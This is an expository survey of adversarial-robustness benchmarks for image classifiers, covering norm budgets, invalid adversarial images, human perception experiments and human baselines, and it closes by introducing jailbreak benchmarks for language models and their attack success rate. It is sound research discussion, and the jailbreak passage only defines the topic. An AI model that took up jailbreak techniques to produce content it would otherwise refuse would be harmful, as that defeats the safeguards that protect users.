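In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced JSMA, the attack that changes only a few pixels, and ran an early test of whether people could still read the altered pictures. They showed handwritten digits to 349 paid participants online, who labelled 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. Accuracy was about 90% when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, but only 71% above that threshold. The threshold equals 112 of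 a digit's 784 pixels, the same limit as in the 2016 claim on RobustML's list.

JSMA is designed to fool a network, though, not to make digits unreadable to people. The experiment showed that digits usually stay readable after this attack, but not that they would after every change to 112 pixels.

Sharif and colleagues tested that stronger claim with 399 participants. A member of the team edited 75 digits by hand while watching the network's answers, until both people and the network were likely to misread them. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, slightly less than the 4.90% that JSMA changed. For CIFAR-10, the team used gradient-based attacks guided by SSIM, a formula that compares the structure of two pictures. One version kept the SSIM high to preserve the picture's appearance, and the other kept it low. Each participant saw only one version of the pictures and chose from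 ten labels.

| Data and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network only | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the participants' average accuracy against the original labels. In the first row, changes of nearly the same size had opposite effects, so we cannot use the number of changed pixels to judge whether the digit is still the same. The CIFAR-10 rows are weaker evidence against today's benchmarks because an ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times the customary budget, and 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might be safe. But DEEPSEC used 0.1 as one of its budgets, and at that size even the attack designed to preserve appearances made people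 noticeably less accurate.

### Networks that ignore real changes

A budget that is too large also rewards wrong answers. If a small change turns a 3 into a 5, a model that still answers "3" is wrong, yet the benchmark counts it as robust. Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example, because the model fails by not changing its answer.

To make these examples, they took a digit and searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts of each candidate. They then moved the original towards it within the budget. For the ℓ0 norm, they also grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied only some of the clusters. In a separate test, one of the researchers edited digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

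| Budget | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average when successful | 55% | – |

The first row matters most, because 0.3 is the usual budget for these digits. If people change their label on 21% of the digits, a classifier that always agrees with people can have a robust accuracy of at most 79% (±8 points, for the sample of 100). The network in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST challenge still had a robust accuracy of 88.00% after years of attacks. It scores higher than the classifier that agrees with people because it keeps the original label on digits that people would relabel. On the digits that people had relabelled at 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time and an adversarially trained one never did.

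A proof of robustness does not protect against this. One defence came with a valid proof of at least 87% accuracy at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 digits for that budget, the defended model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 digits made by hand, the model agreed with people on 12%, about the same as random guessing. The proof guaranteed that the model would keep its answer, but for many of these digits that answer was no longer right.

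Such a network can still do well on ordinary test pictures because the data contain shortcuts. For example, 8s in this collection tend to have many bright pixels. That pattern still predicts the label after changes of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

Photographs have similar problems. Tramèr and colleagues show that a change can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple and still have the same ℓ2 size as random noise that is almost invisible. They also cite a case where an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print. Cats and shower curtains are both ImageNet classes. These changes exceed RobustBench's budgets, so they leave open whether the customary budgets for photographs are safe.

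### The leading CIFAR-10 model and its invalid images

That question became pressing when Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far CIFAR-10 robustness could rise. For perfect synthetic pictures, their formula puts *E*, the part of the loss that remains at any scale, at 0.48. They converted losses to accuracies with a straight line fitted to their trained networks, which gives

$$1.2575-0.7496\times 0.48\approx 0.898.$$

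Accuracy would therefore level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. A second version of the formula puts *E* at 0.52, which the same line converts to 86.8%. The ceiling is also extrapolated a long way, from networks that score about 74% or less. It could result from a flaw in the formula, or from the attack leaving about one picture in ten without a recognisable object of the labelled class.

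The researchers saved the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network at 8/255. Three members of the team labelled all of them, rated their confidence in each label as high or low, and then labelled the originals. OpenAI's GPT-4 also labelled the altered pictures. The people were about 25% less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the altered pictures correctly.

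The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. The confidence requirement was meant to stop a lucky guess from making a picture valid. By this standard, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid adversarial images, which stayed within the budget but were no longer recognisable to people as their labelled class. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. Most of the others were too unclear to recognise.

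| | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated average for people | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The network's new score is 7,371 correct answers out of 9,273 rather than out of 10,000. The correction makes a perfect score look more attainable, but the gap between the network and people grew slightly, from 16.75 to 16.97 points.

### How much weight the study can bear

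Bartoldson and colleagues showed their raters only the 2,629 pictures that the network got wrong, and assumed that people would get the other 7,371 right. The overall human score of 90.46% therefore implies an average of about 64% on the pictures the raters saw. If they had got 95% of the others right, the overall score would be 86.8%. That 95% is not a pessimistic guess, since Sharif and colleagues' participants scored only 91% to 93% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. However, those participants were paid strangers, while Bartoldson and colleagues' raters knew the classes well.

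The network's corrected score has a similar bias. Removing pictures only from the network's errors raises its score, but its successes may also include invalid pictures, as they did for the digit networks. If 500 of the 7,371 successes were invalid, the fair score would be 6,871 out of 8,773, or 78.3%. The correction would disappear only if invalid pictures were as common among the successes as among the errors, which seems unlikely.

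Some of the 727 pictures may also have been unclear before the attack. The raters mislabelled more than a tenth of the original versions, which is unsurprising because the pictures were tiny and hard for the network to classify. The panel was also small and unusual, since it consisted of three colleagues who knew what they were studying. The researchers recognised this, put some of the pictures in an online quiz, and offered to share more so that others could add ratings.

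The attack also targeted one network, not the raters. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures do not measure how people would perform under a direct attack, which experiments like *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) attempt. Attacking a different network would produce different changes, so the share of invalid pictures would probably differ too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that pictures made by attacking robust networks mislead people more easily, so the share may well be highest at the top of the leaderboard.

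The close match between the 90% ceiling and the raters' 90.46% is therefore suggestive at best. Both numbers could easily move by several points, and the digit results show that a network can score higher than a classifier that always agrees with people. The finding that the usual budget produces many invalid pictures is much firmer. Even if half of the 727 were misjudged, more than 360 of the model's recorded errors would not be fair errors, while RobustBench's first and second CIFAR-10 models are only 61 pictures apart.

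### Removing bad pictures or shrinking the budget

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid pictures from the benchmark. A fixed list of 727 would not work well for other networks, because attacking those networks would leave some of the listed pictures recognisable and make others unrecognisable. But asking three people to label every failure of all 99 CIFAR-10 entries would take at least 780,000 judgements. Labelling a random sample would be more practical. With 200 of a network's failures, the 95% margin of error on the invalid share is about 6 percentage points, which gives a margin of only about 1.5 points on the leading network's corrected score.

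An alternative is to keep the picture and let people correct the label. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) counted a network's answer to an adversarial picture as correct if at least four of five online workers agreed with it. In one version of the test, the workers saw the network's answer next to the picture, which makes agreement more likely. Bartoldson and colleagues' method is safer because their raters had to choose a label themselves.

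A smaller budget needs no raters, and it should produce fewer invalid pictures. The difficulty is choosing it. For each picture there is a smallest change that would make people give another label,

$$\varepsilon^{*}(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta) \text{ is a different class}\},$$

and it varies a great deal. A bird that fills the frame takes a large ℓ2 change to hide, but a bird in the distance takes a small one. A single budget that is safe for the distant bird is needlessly strict for the other. Sharif and colleagues consider setting a separate limit for each picture, but point out that nobody has a principled automatic way to do it.

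Smaller budgets did not fully solve the problem for digits either. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained at an ℓ∞ budget below 0.1 were already worse than an undefended network at detecting the larger, meaningful changes the researchers made. A safe budget therefore makes the score fairer but does not guarantee that the winning model's judgements match people's.

### Distances that imitate perception

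A better distance might remove the need for a compromise, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is at least as hard as solving the classification task itself. Suppose a distance always put two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes. A programmer could then store one labelled picture of every class and give each new picture the label of its nearest neighbour, and that classifier would never make a mistake. A benchmark can use an imperfect distance, as long as changes within the budget preserve the label and few harmless changes fall outside it.

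SSIM, the formula that Sharif and colleagues used to guide their attacks, is not a good enough measure of how similar two pictures look to people. Identical pictures score 1, but a picture of a horse and a slightly rotated copy scored only 0.36. Two photographs of different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 for one of them and a noisy copy of itself. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) built a public database of human ratings of adversarial pictures and used it to test fifteen such formulas as replacements for norms.

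*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead lets the attacker make any change that keeps the LPIPS distance between the original and altered pictures below a set limit. LPIPS is a distance learned by a neural network. To compute it, a program passes both pictures through an image network and records the internal signals at several layers. It then rescales the signals so that their overall strength does not matter, weights them according to a large set of human similarity judgements, and measures how far apart they are.

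But LPIPS is itself a neural network, so it is also vulnerable to adversarial changes. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) compares how people and similarity metrics rank two pictures by their similarity to a third. Changes that people cannot see often reversed the metrics' ranking but not the people's. An attacker under an LPIPS limit could exploit this weakness by searching for pictures that the metric wrongly accepts as similar. *R-LPIPS* (2023) tries to make the metric more robust. Any benchmark that adopted such a distance would have to specify one exact version of it, as it does for the attacks, because retraining the metric would change which pictures are allowed.

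*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) has people judge similarity during the search instead of imitating their judgement. The process converged within a few rounds, so it is feasible for a small number of pictures, but hardly for 10,000 pictures and 99 models.

### Testing several kinds of change

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* argues that no single, simply defined kind of change is likely to be enough. A benchmark could let the attacker choose among ℓ∞ noise, rotations and other changes, and count a picture as a success only if the model withstands them all. This would catch a model that fails on rotated pictures, but it would still allow every invalid picture that any one of the rules allows. Sharif and colleagues make the general point that accepting changes that meet either of two limits can't repair a limit that lets label-changing pictures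 through. Requiring changes to meet both limits would forbid every harmless change that either limit forbids.

Training on harmless changes may bring networks closer to human judgement. When Tramèr and colleagues trained digit networks on small rotations and shifts as well as ℓ∞ noise, the networks agreed with people more often on the invariance examples. Networks trained this way with large noise budgets still did worse than an undefended network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) retrains networks on invariance examples themselves. Ten people labelled 500 of them, and the most common answer for each became its new training label.

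### A contest without a budget

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, dropped the budget and had people judge every successful attack. The task in their contest was to tell whether a picture showed a bird or a bicycle. An attacker with full access to the model could submit any picture, including a new photograph. The attack succeeded if all the human judges agreed on one answer and the model confidently gave the other. A single success broke the defence, and the first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

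A model could also abstain. To stop it from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures. Abstaining was always acceptable on attacked pictures. This allowance suits a system that can hand difficult cases to a person, but it would be too lenient for a driverless car that has to act at once.

Before the full contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: small rotations and shifts, SPSA under an ℓ∞ limit, and an ℓ2 attack. An ordinary network kept 92.2% accuracy under the rotations and shifts but only 1.6% under SPSA. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all three attacks. According to the project page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, the organisers were verifying this result and preparing to launch the full contest.

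They do not seem to have launched it. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the page dates that announcement to April 2020. Good First Issue's entry for the project, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, was updated in December 2025 and lists the last code change as September 2020. So nobody knows whether the winning warm-up model would have lasted 90 days. Brown and colleagues had expected many entries to do well on the fixed attacks without being robust to others.

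Even a full contest could not have shown which defence was better if attackers had broken all of them, because the format counts each defence only as broken or unbroken. The contest also needed judges for every submission, and the rules limited each team to ten attacks a day. A large competition with unrestricted attacks is possible, though. Alibaba Security's *CVPR-2021 AIC Phase VI Track2* (2021) used ImageNet, offered $100,000 and attracted 1,559 teams.

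### Real attackers and norm limits

Gilmer and colleagues question whether small changes are the right thing to test. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Attackers usually face some other constraint, or none.

| What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| The content must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
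| The input must not look suspicious | Disguising a banned visitor to get past cameras and guards |
| The input must carry a message or a working program | Spam and malware |
| Nothing about the input | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People who watch a pirated boxing match do not mind if the picture is cropped or has a wide border. A spammer can design an image from scratch, with no original to stay close to. Even the popular example of a subtly altered stop sign does not fit well with rules that limit attackers to small changes. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Gilmer and colleagues add that a sign classifier that is more robust to invisible changes but less accurate on ordinary signs isn't obviously an improvement.

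Defenders of norm budgets can reply that passing a norm-bounded test is necessary but not sufficient, much as Carlini and colleagues argue about freer attackers. Brown and colleagues' contest similarly began with restricted attacks and moved to unrestricted ones only after somebody had beaten the restricted ones.

The reply is sound when two conditions hold. First, the altered pictures must still show their labelled class, but in over a quarter of the leading CIFAR-10 model's failures they did not. Second, the attacker must be able to set individual pixel values. Someone uploading a file can do this, but someone holding a printed mask up to a camera cannot, so a face scanner could fail the norm test and still be safe from the people who try to fool it.

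Even then, the reply justifies using the test to reject weak models, not as a target to train for at any budget. The digit networks with the highest norm scores were among the worst at detecting when a digit had really changed. For a security product, it is better to follow Gilmer and colleagues' advice and start with what a plausible attacker wants and can do. Their objection is much weaker when a researcher only wants to know how machine and human vision differ, and they explicitly exclude such non-security research from their criticism.

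## Human performance as the level to reach

A researcher who wants to know how machine and human vision differ needs a human score to set beside the model's. "Human-level robustness" can mean at least three things:

- Same-picture accuracy: the model and people do equally well on the same altered pictures.
- Worst-case accuracy: the model and people do equally well when an attacker makes separate pictures for each of them, aimed at their own weaknesses.
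- Matching answers: the model gives the answers that people give, including their mistakes.

Let *c*_f be 1 when the model is right about a picture and 0 when it is wrong, and let *c*_h be the same for a person. Equal same-picture accuracy and equal worst-case accuracy are then

$$\frac1N\sum_i c_f(x_i+\delta_i)=\frac1N\sum_i c_h(x_i+\delta_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1N\sum_i\min_{\delta}c_f(x_i+\delta)=\frac1N\sum_i\min_{\delta}c_h(x_i+\delta).$$

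The equation on the left uses the same change δᵢ for the model and the person. The equation on the right uses the worst allowed change for each, meaning the one that most harms that participant's performance.

Suppose one person and three models label the same ten altered pictures, each of a cat or a dog. Suppose also that an attacker who had complete knowledge of the person's brain could limit the person to six correct answers.

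| | Wrong on the ten shared pictures | Right on the ten shared pictures | Right when attacked directly | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 9, 10 | 8 | 6 | – |
| Model A | 1, 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Model B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Model C | 9, 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

Model A matches the person only in accuracy on the shared pictures, and Model B only in worst-case accuracy. Model C gives the person's answer to every shared picture, so its accuracy on them must also match, but a direct attack defeats it completely. A model that gave the person's answer to every picture within the budget would also match the person's worst-case accuracy, but nobody can test every picture.

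### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Something like model A already exists. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reviews a 2021 comparison of 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or restyled pictures. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to people's average accuracy, and two exceeded it. Despite these averages, no network came near people on blurred pictures.

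The networks also made different mistakes. To measure this, researchers use error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong (*o*) with how often that would happen by chance (*e*):

$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e},\qquad e=p_f\,p_h+(1-p_f)(1-p_h),$$

where *p*_f and *p*_h are the two accuracies. Model A and the person are each right 80% of the time, so chance alone would give an *e* of 0.68. They are actually both right or both wrong on 60% of the pictures, so κ is −0.25. Model C has a κ of 1. In the 2021 comparison, even the best networks were only about half as consistent with people as people were with one another.

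Comparing people and networks by their accuracy on the same pictures also depends heavily on who chooses the pictures. A benchmark designer could make either people or networks score higher by choosing the distortion. In an older experiment that Wichmann and Geirhos describe, people still named 50–60% of objects correctly through random noise that reduced three networks to chance accuracy. Networks trained on a particular distortion then beat people on it, but improved little or not at all on others.

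Pictures made by attacking a model favour people in the same way. The 90.46% estimate for people on CIFAR-10, for example, comes from changes aimed at a network. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with a geometric mask that had been especially effective against some of the models they tested. Six people scored above 93% at every opacity, while the accuracy of most of the five models compared with them often fell sharply, even with the lightest mask. This shows that people could still recognise the masked pictures, which the test was partly meant to check. A mask chosen for its effect on people might have given a different result.

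### Why people's worst-case accuracy is unknown

White-box attacks need gradients, which nobody can compute through a person. Attacks that use only a model's answers don't help much either. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries per picture. At about six seconds per answer, a typical pace in an online experiment, 5,000 answers would take a person more than eight hours. Wichmann and Geirhos add that human answers are partly random and depend on what the person has just seen. A search that compares one answer with the next would therefore soon go wrong.

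Human error is also hard to define, because image benchmarks rely on people to say what a picture shows. If the right answer is whatever people say, their worst-case accuracy is 100% by definition. An experiment on human errors needs another standard, such as the label of the original picture or the answer people give when they have plenty of time.

Researchers test people on adversarial examples made for networks. As with any attack, the resulting accuracy is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The bound may be very loose, since examples made for one network are often much less effective against another. Comparing people's accuracy on these examples with a model's accuracy under AutoAttack, which targets that model directly, gives people the easier test.

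### Experiments with borrowed attacks

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because changes that fool many networks are more likely to fool another observer. They also put a layer in front of the networks to blur the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. The ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, eight times the usual budget for ImageNet.

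Each of the 38 participants looked at a cross on a screen, saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, and then saw ten flashes of a random pattern meant to interrupt further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". Some pictures were unaltered, and others had a change designed to make networks give the opposite answer. As a control, a third set of pictures had the same kind of change turned upside down, which damages the picture about as much but no longer lines up with its contents.

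| Pair of classes | Participants | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the change upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The last column is more informative because it separates the effect of the attack from that of simply damaging the image. Its counts are modest evidence on their own, since a fair coin would come up heads at least 22 times in 35 tosses about 9% of the time. Averages over all trials gave clearer results, with *p* below 0.001 for the pets and vegetables and below 0.05 for the spiders and snakes.

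In another test, both available answers were wrong. For example, participants might see an image of an aeroplane, altered so that networks would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the answer the attacker had targeted significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. This is the strongest evidence that the changes carried some meaning for them, because poor picture quality would not push people towards one particular wrong answer.

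The experiment does not show that people have adversarial examples in the usual sense. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that participants were only about 75% accurate to begin with, where guessing gives 50%, and that the classes in each pair were related. The pictures also extended well outside the sharp centre of vision. With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people with enough time may really be more robust, or may be just as vulnerable to attacks that nobody can compute. Testing people with attacks designed for computer models cannot show which explanation is correct.

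Later experiments used smaller changes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues made two altered versions of a picture, so that a network would see a cat in one and, for example, a truck in the other. They then asked people which version looked more like a cat. People chose the expected version more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2/255. But the participants had to choose one, so their preference doesn't show that they saw a cat.

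Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects in *Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs*. Small image changes made with ordinary networks hardly affected what people reported, but changes of similar size made with adversarially trained networks often did affect it, and could steer people towards a chosen category. An attack's effect on people therefore depends on the network used to make it, and better networks may lower people's measured accuracy further. These results also fit the finding that attacks on robust networks produce many invalid adversarial images. When most people give the altered picture a new label, one can say either that the attack fooled them or that it changed the picture's class. A benchmark has to choose one of these descriptions before it can score human performance.

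### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos believe that people have no true adversarial examples. They call this the crocodile conjecture, after an attack on ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet network. The attack changed each pixel value in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of the brightness range, and the network labelled the result an African crocodile. They conjecture that no change this small could make a person see a crocodile.

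They also say that proving them wrong would require people to answer "crocodile" when choosing between "banana" and "crocodile", with the picture in the centre of their gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. Hard pictures, ambiguous pictures and optical illusions would not count because they depend on special pictures, whereas an attacker can fool a network starting from almost any photograph.

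The main argument is that people recognize objects by shape. When people see the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, nearly all say "cat". Networks trained on ImageNet classified such images by texture 57.1% to 82.8% of the time, depending on their design. A 1% change can alter a fine texture but not an outline, so an observer who relies on outlines should be hard to fool. The argument is plausible, but it rests on what we know about human vision, not on failed attacks on people.

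Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't provide the human accuracy figure a benchmark needs. Its 1% limit is about 2.6/255, below the usual budgets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The conjecture also concerns attacks that turn any picture into any chosen class, while robust accuracy counts every wrong label. People might never mistake a banana for a crocodile and still confuse many small pictures of cats and dogs at 8/255. Veerabadran and colleagues found an effect at 2/255, which is within the conjecture's limit, but it doesn't refute the conjecture because nobody mistook the picture for a cat.

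### Pictures made to split robust classifiers

It is easier to test whether robust models give the same answers as people, because this doesn't require adversarial attacks on people. In November 2026 Reznik, Sipper and colleagues published *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a large experiment on this question. They created new pictures, rather than altering photographs, so that two robust classifiers confidently disagreed about each one. They then asked people which classifier was right.

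They used four adversarially trained ImageNet models and eight easily distinguished classes, including lion, race car and container ship. For each picture, they assigned class *A* to one model and class *B* to another, and searched for a picture *x* that minimised

$$-\log f(A\mid x)-\log g(B\mid x),$$

where *f* and *g* are the probabilities that the two models assign. If both probabilities are 0.9, the total is about 0.2. If one of them falls to 0.01, the total is about 4.7, so the search has to satisfy both models.

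When earlier researchers set robust models against each other by searching over raw pixels, they often produced patterns that people couldn't recognise. Reznik and colleagues instead adjusted the 130 input values of BigGAN, a network that generates ImageNet-style pictures. Their search tried 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds and used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. They produced three pictures for each combination of six model pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, for a total of 1,008.

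Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 of the pictures, so that every picture had ten judgements. They chose between the two classes without a time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The researchers measured how predictable people were by predicting each person's answer from the majority answer of the other nine who judged the same picture.

| Model | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 4/255 | Agreement with people on the pictures made to split it from another model |
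|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| Majority of other people | – | 85.0–86.8% |

The models did no better when people were sure. They matched 48.0% to 52.6% of the answers that people marked "certain", while the majority answer from other people matched about 93%. When the researchers accounted for the strength of each preference, two of the models showed a weak positive relation to human judgement.

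The design of the experiment explains much of why these figures are so low. Each picture has two possible answers and the two models give opposite ones, so every human answer matches exactly one of them. Each pair of models therefore averages 50% whatever people answer, and so do the four figures in the table. This would be true even if all four models agreed with people on nearly every ordinary photograph. Two people would also average 50% on pictures they confidently disagreed about, if such pictures could be found.

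The design allows a single model to do well. In a simulation where people's answers followed one model's preferences, that model matched them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. If one of the four had been that close to people, the other three would have averaged about 38%. No model stood out like this, so the experiment rules out that one of the four already has human-like category boundaries, but it doesn't measure how far they all are from having them.

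The better evidence comes from 17 other robust models from RobustBench, which Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures, so the design does not fix their average. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14.0 points (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0). The best of the 17 reached 73.2%. The models also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, which suggests that they do not share a way of judging the pictures that differs from the human one.

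The conditions still favoured people somewhat. The pictures exploited weaknesses in four ImageNet models, and the 17 models were also trained on ImageNet, so they probably shared some of those weaknesses. None of the pictures targeted weaknesses in the participants. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have hidden weaknesses too, an idea they credit to the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte. The 14-point gap is therefore good evidence that people and models differ on these pictures, but the gap on ordinary photographs could be much smaller.

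Among the 17 models, neither size nor accuracy on clean or attacked pictures was significantly related to agreement with people. With so few models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.49 or more to be significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate relation. It also included no ordinary models, so it can't show whether adversarial training moved models towards human judgement. Earlier work on digits and CIFAR-10 suggests that it did. When researchers made pictures on which a robust model and an ordinary one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one.

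This does not contradict the models' robustness scores, because adversarial training trains a model to keep its answer the same for pictures close to a training photograph and gives no direct guidance about pictures farther away, such as these. High robust accuracy is therefore not proof that a model's categories match those of humans, and robustness cannot be inferred from human-looking gradients either.

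### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

People also serve as the standard for consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer easy text and picture questions correctly every time. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the questions include a picture and 432 are private.

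The main score gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on all four tries. If *c*(*v*, *t*) is 1 when the answer to variant *v* on try *t* is right, the score for one family is

$$\min_{v,t\,\in\,\{1,2,3,4\}} c(v,t).$$

On a stricter score, a question counts as zero if any of 16 answers to it is wrong. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% on the stricter score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they could answer the questions but not reliably.

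If mistakes were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual rate is 85.8%, so the mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of families. An average over single answers doesn't show this, but someone who finds a weak family can keep asking about it.

The minimum makes the score resemble robust accuracy, but *Humanity's First Exam* is not an attack benchmark. Every model gets the same questions, and no program searches for the wording that would lower a particular model's score the most. Sixteen fixed trials give an upper bound on worst-case reliability, because a directed search could find failures in families that a model passed. The exam does show that models can fail easy tasks without any attacker. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for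 31% and miscounted objects for 23%. Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

The choice of questions again favours people. The exam included a question only if people could solve it without special knowledge and at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. This excluded questions that people often get wrong and models always get right. People also make slips, and someone who answers 99% of such questions correctly, with independent mistakes, would get all 16 right only 85% of the time. That is almost exactly the five best models' average of 85.8%. Showing that this average is worse than human performance would require scoring people by the same strict rule.

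### Collecting a human baseline

The human experiments behind these comparisons differ in nearly every respect, so their scores are not interchangeable.

| Experiment | People | Viewing time | Answers to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 | 63 or 71 ms, then a mask | 2 |
| The 2021 comparison in Wichmann and Geirhos | 90 | 200 ms, then a mask | 16 |
| Zimmerli and colleagues | 6 | No limit | 10 |
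| Reznik and colleagues | 60 | No limit | 2 |

How long people see each picture should depend on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A limit of 200 milliseconds allows about one glance, and a mask shown afterwards cuts short further processing in the brain. Wichmann and Geirhos use these conditions for a fairer comparison with networks that process a picture in a single pass. People should have unlimited time when they are deciding whether an altered picture still shows its labelled class, or when their results will support a claim that a model could replace a person who has time to look. A designer with enough resources should test people under both conditions, because the difference shows how much they gain from a longer look.

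The number of answer options affects the score through guessing. If people know the answer to a share *q* of the pictures and guess evenly among *k* options on the rest, their accuracy *p* gives

$$q=\frac{p-1/k}{1-1/k}.$$

If people guess at random when they don't know the answer, an accuracy of 75% means they knew 50% of the answers with two options but 72% with ten. The model should choose from the same list as people. Zimmerli and colleagues restricted their models to the ten classes that people could choose. For ImageNet, the designer also has to merge narrow classes, since few people can tell 120 breeds of dog apart. If some pictures may be unrecognisable, "none of these" should be an option, because otherwise people who are confused have to pick a class they may not believe is right.

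Raters should have no stake in the result, and there should be enough of them to measure how much they differ. Six people looking at 25 pictures per level can show that a task is easy, but each picture is worth four points of a person's score, so the baseline is too imprecise to compare with models a point or two apart. Reznik and colleagues included five obvious pictures to catch inattentive participants and repeated 30 others to check for consistency. They set their exclusion rules in a pilot study and then removed four of 64 participants. To compute margins of error, they resampled both the people and the pictures, because a new experiment would use different people and different pictures.

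Collecting this much data is cheap. The 60 participants earned $12 an hour for 20-minute sessions, or about $240 in total for 10,080 judgements. At that rate, collecting three judgements on each of 200 failures for each of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench would cost about $1,400 in pay.

Agreement between raters sets the level a model can reasonably reach, but the figure depends on how it is computed. Suppose eight of ten people call a picture a lion and two call it a ship. Predicting each person's answer from the majority of the other nine gives "lion" every time, which is right for 80% of them. Two people picked at random agree only 64% of the time. For the same reason, Reznik and colleagues report 85.9% when a majority predicts each person's answer and 81.3% when one person's answer predicts another's. A model's agreement with individuals should be compared with the 81.3%, because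 the model also gives a single answer.

Finally, people and models need to be tested on the same pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues tested people on a sample and the models on the whole set, so part of any difference could come from the choice of pictures. The panel that judged the leading CIFAR-10 model's failures had a similar limitation. The designer should also publish the pictures with every individual answer, as Reznik and colleagues did, so that others can compare a new model with the same people without recruiting them again.

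## What carries over to language models

A robustness benchmark for language models also needs an attacker, because putting the same fixed questions to every model does not test the worst case. Most existing benchmarks of this kind deal with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attacker gets a harmful response, so lower is better.

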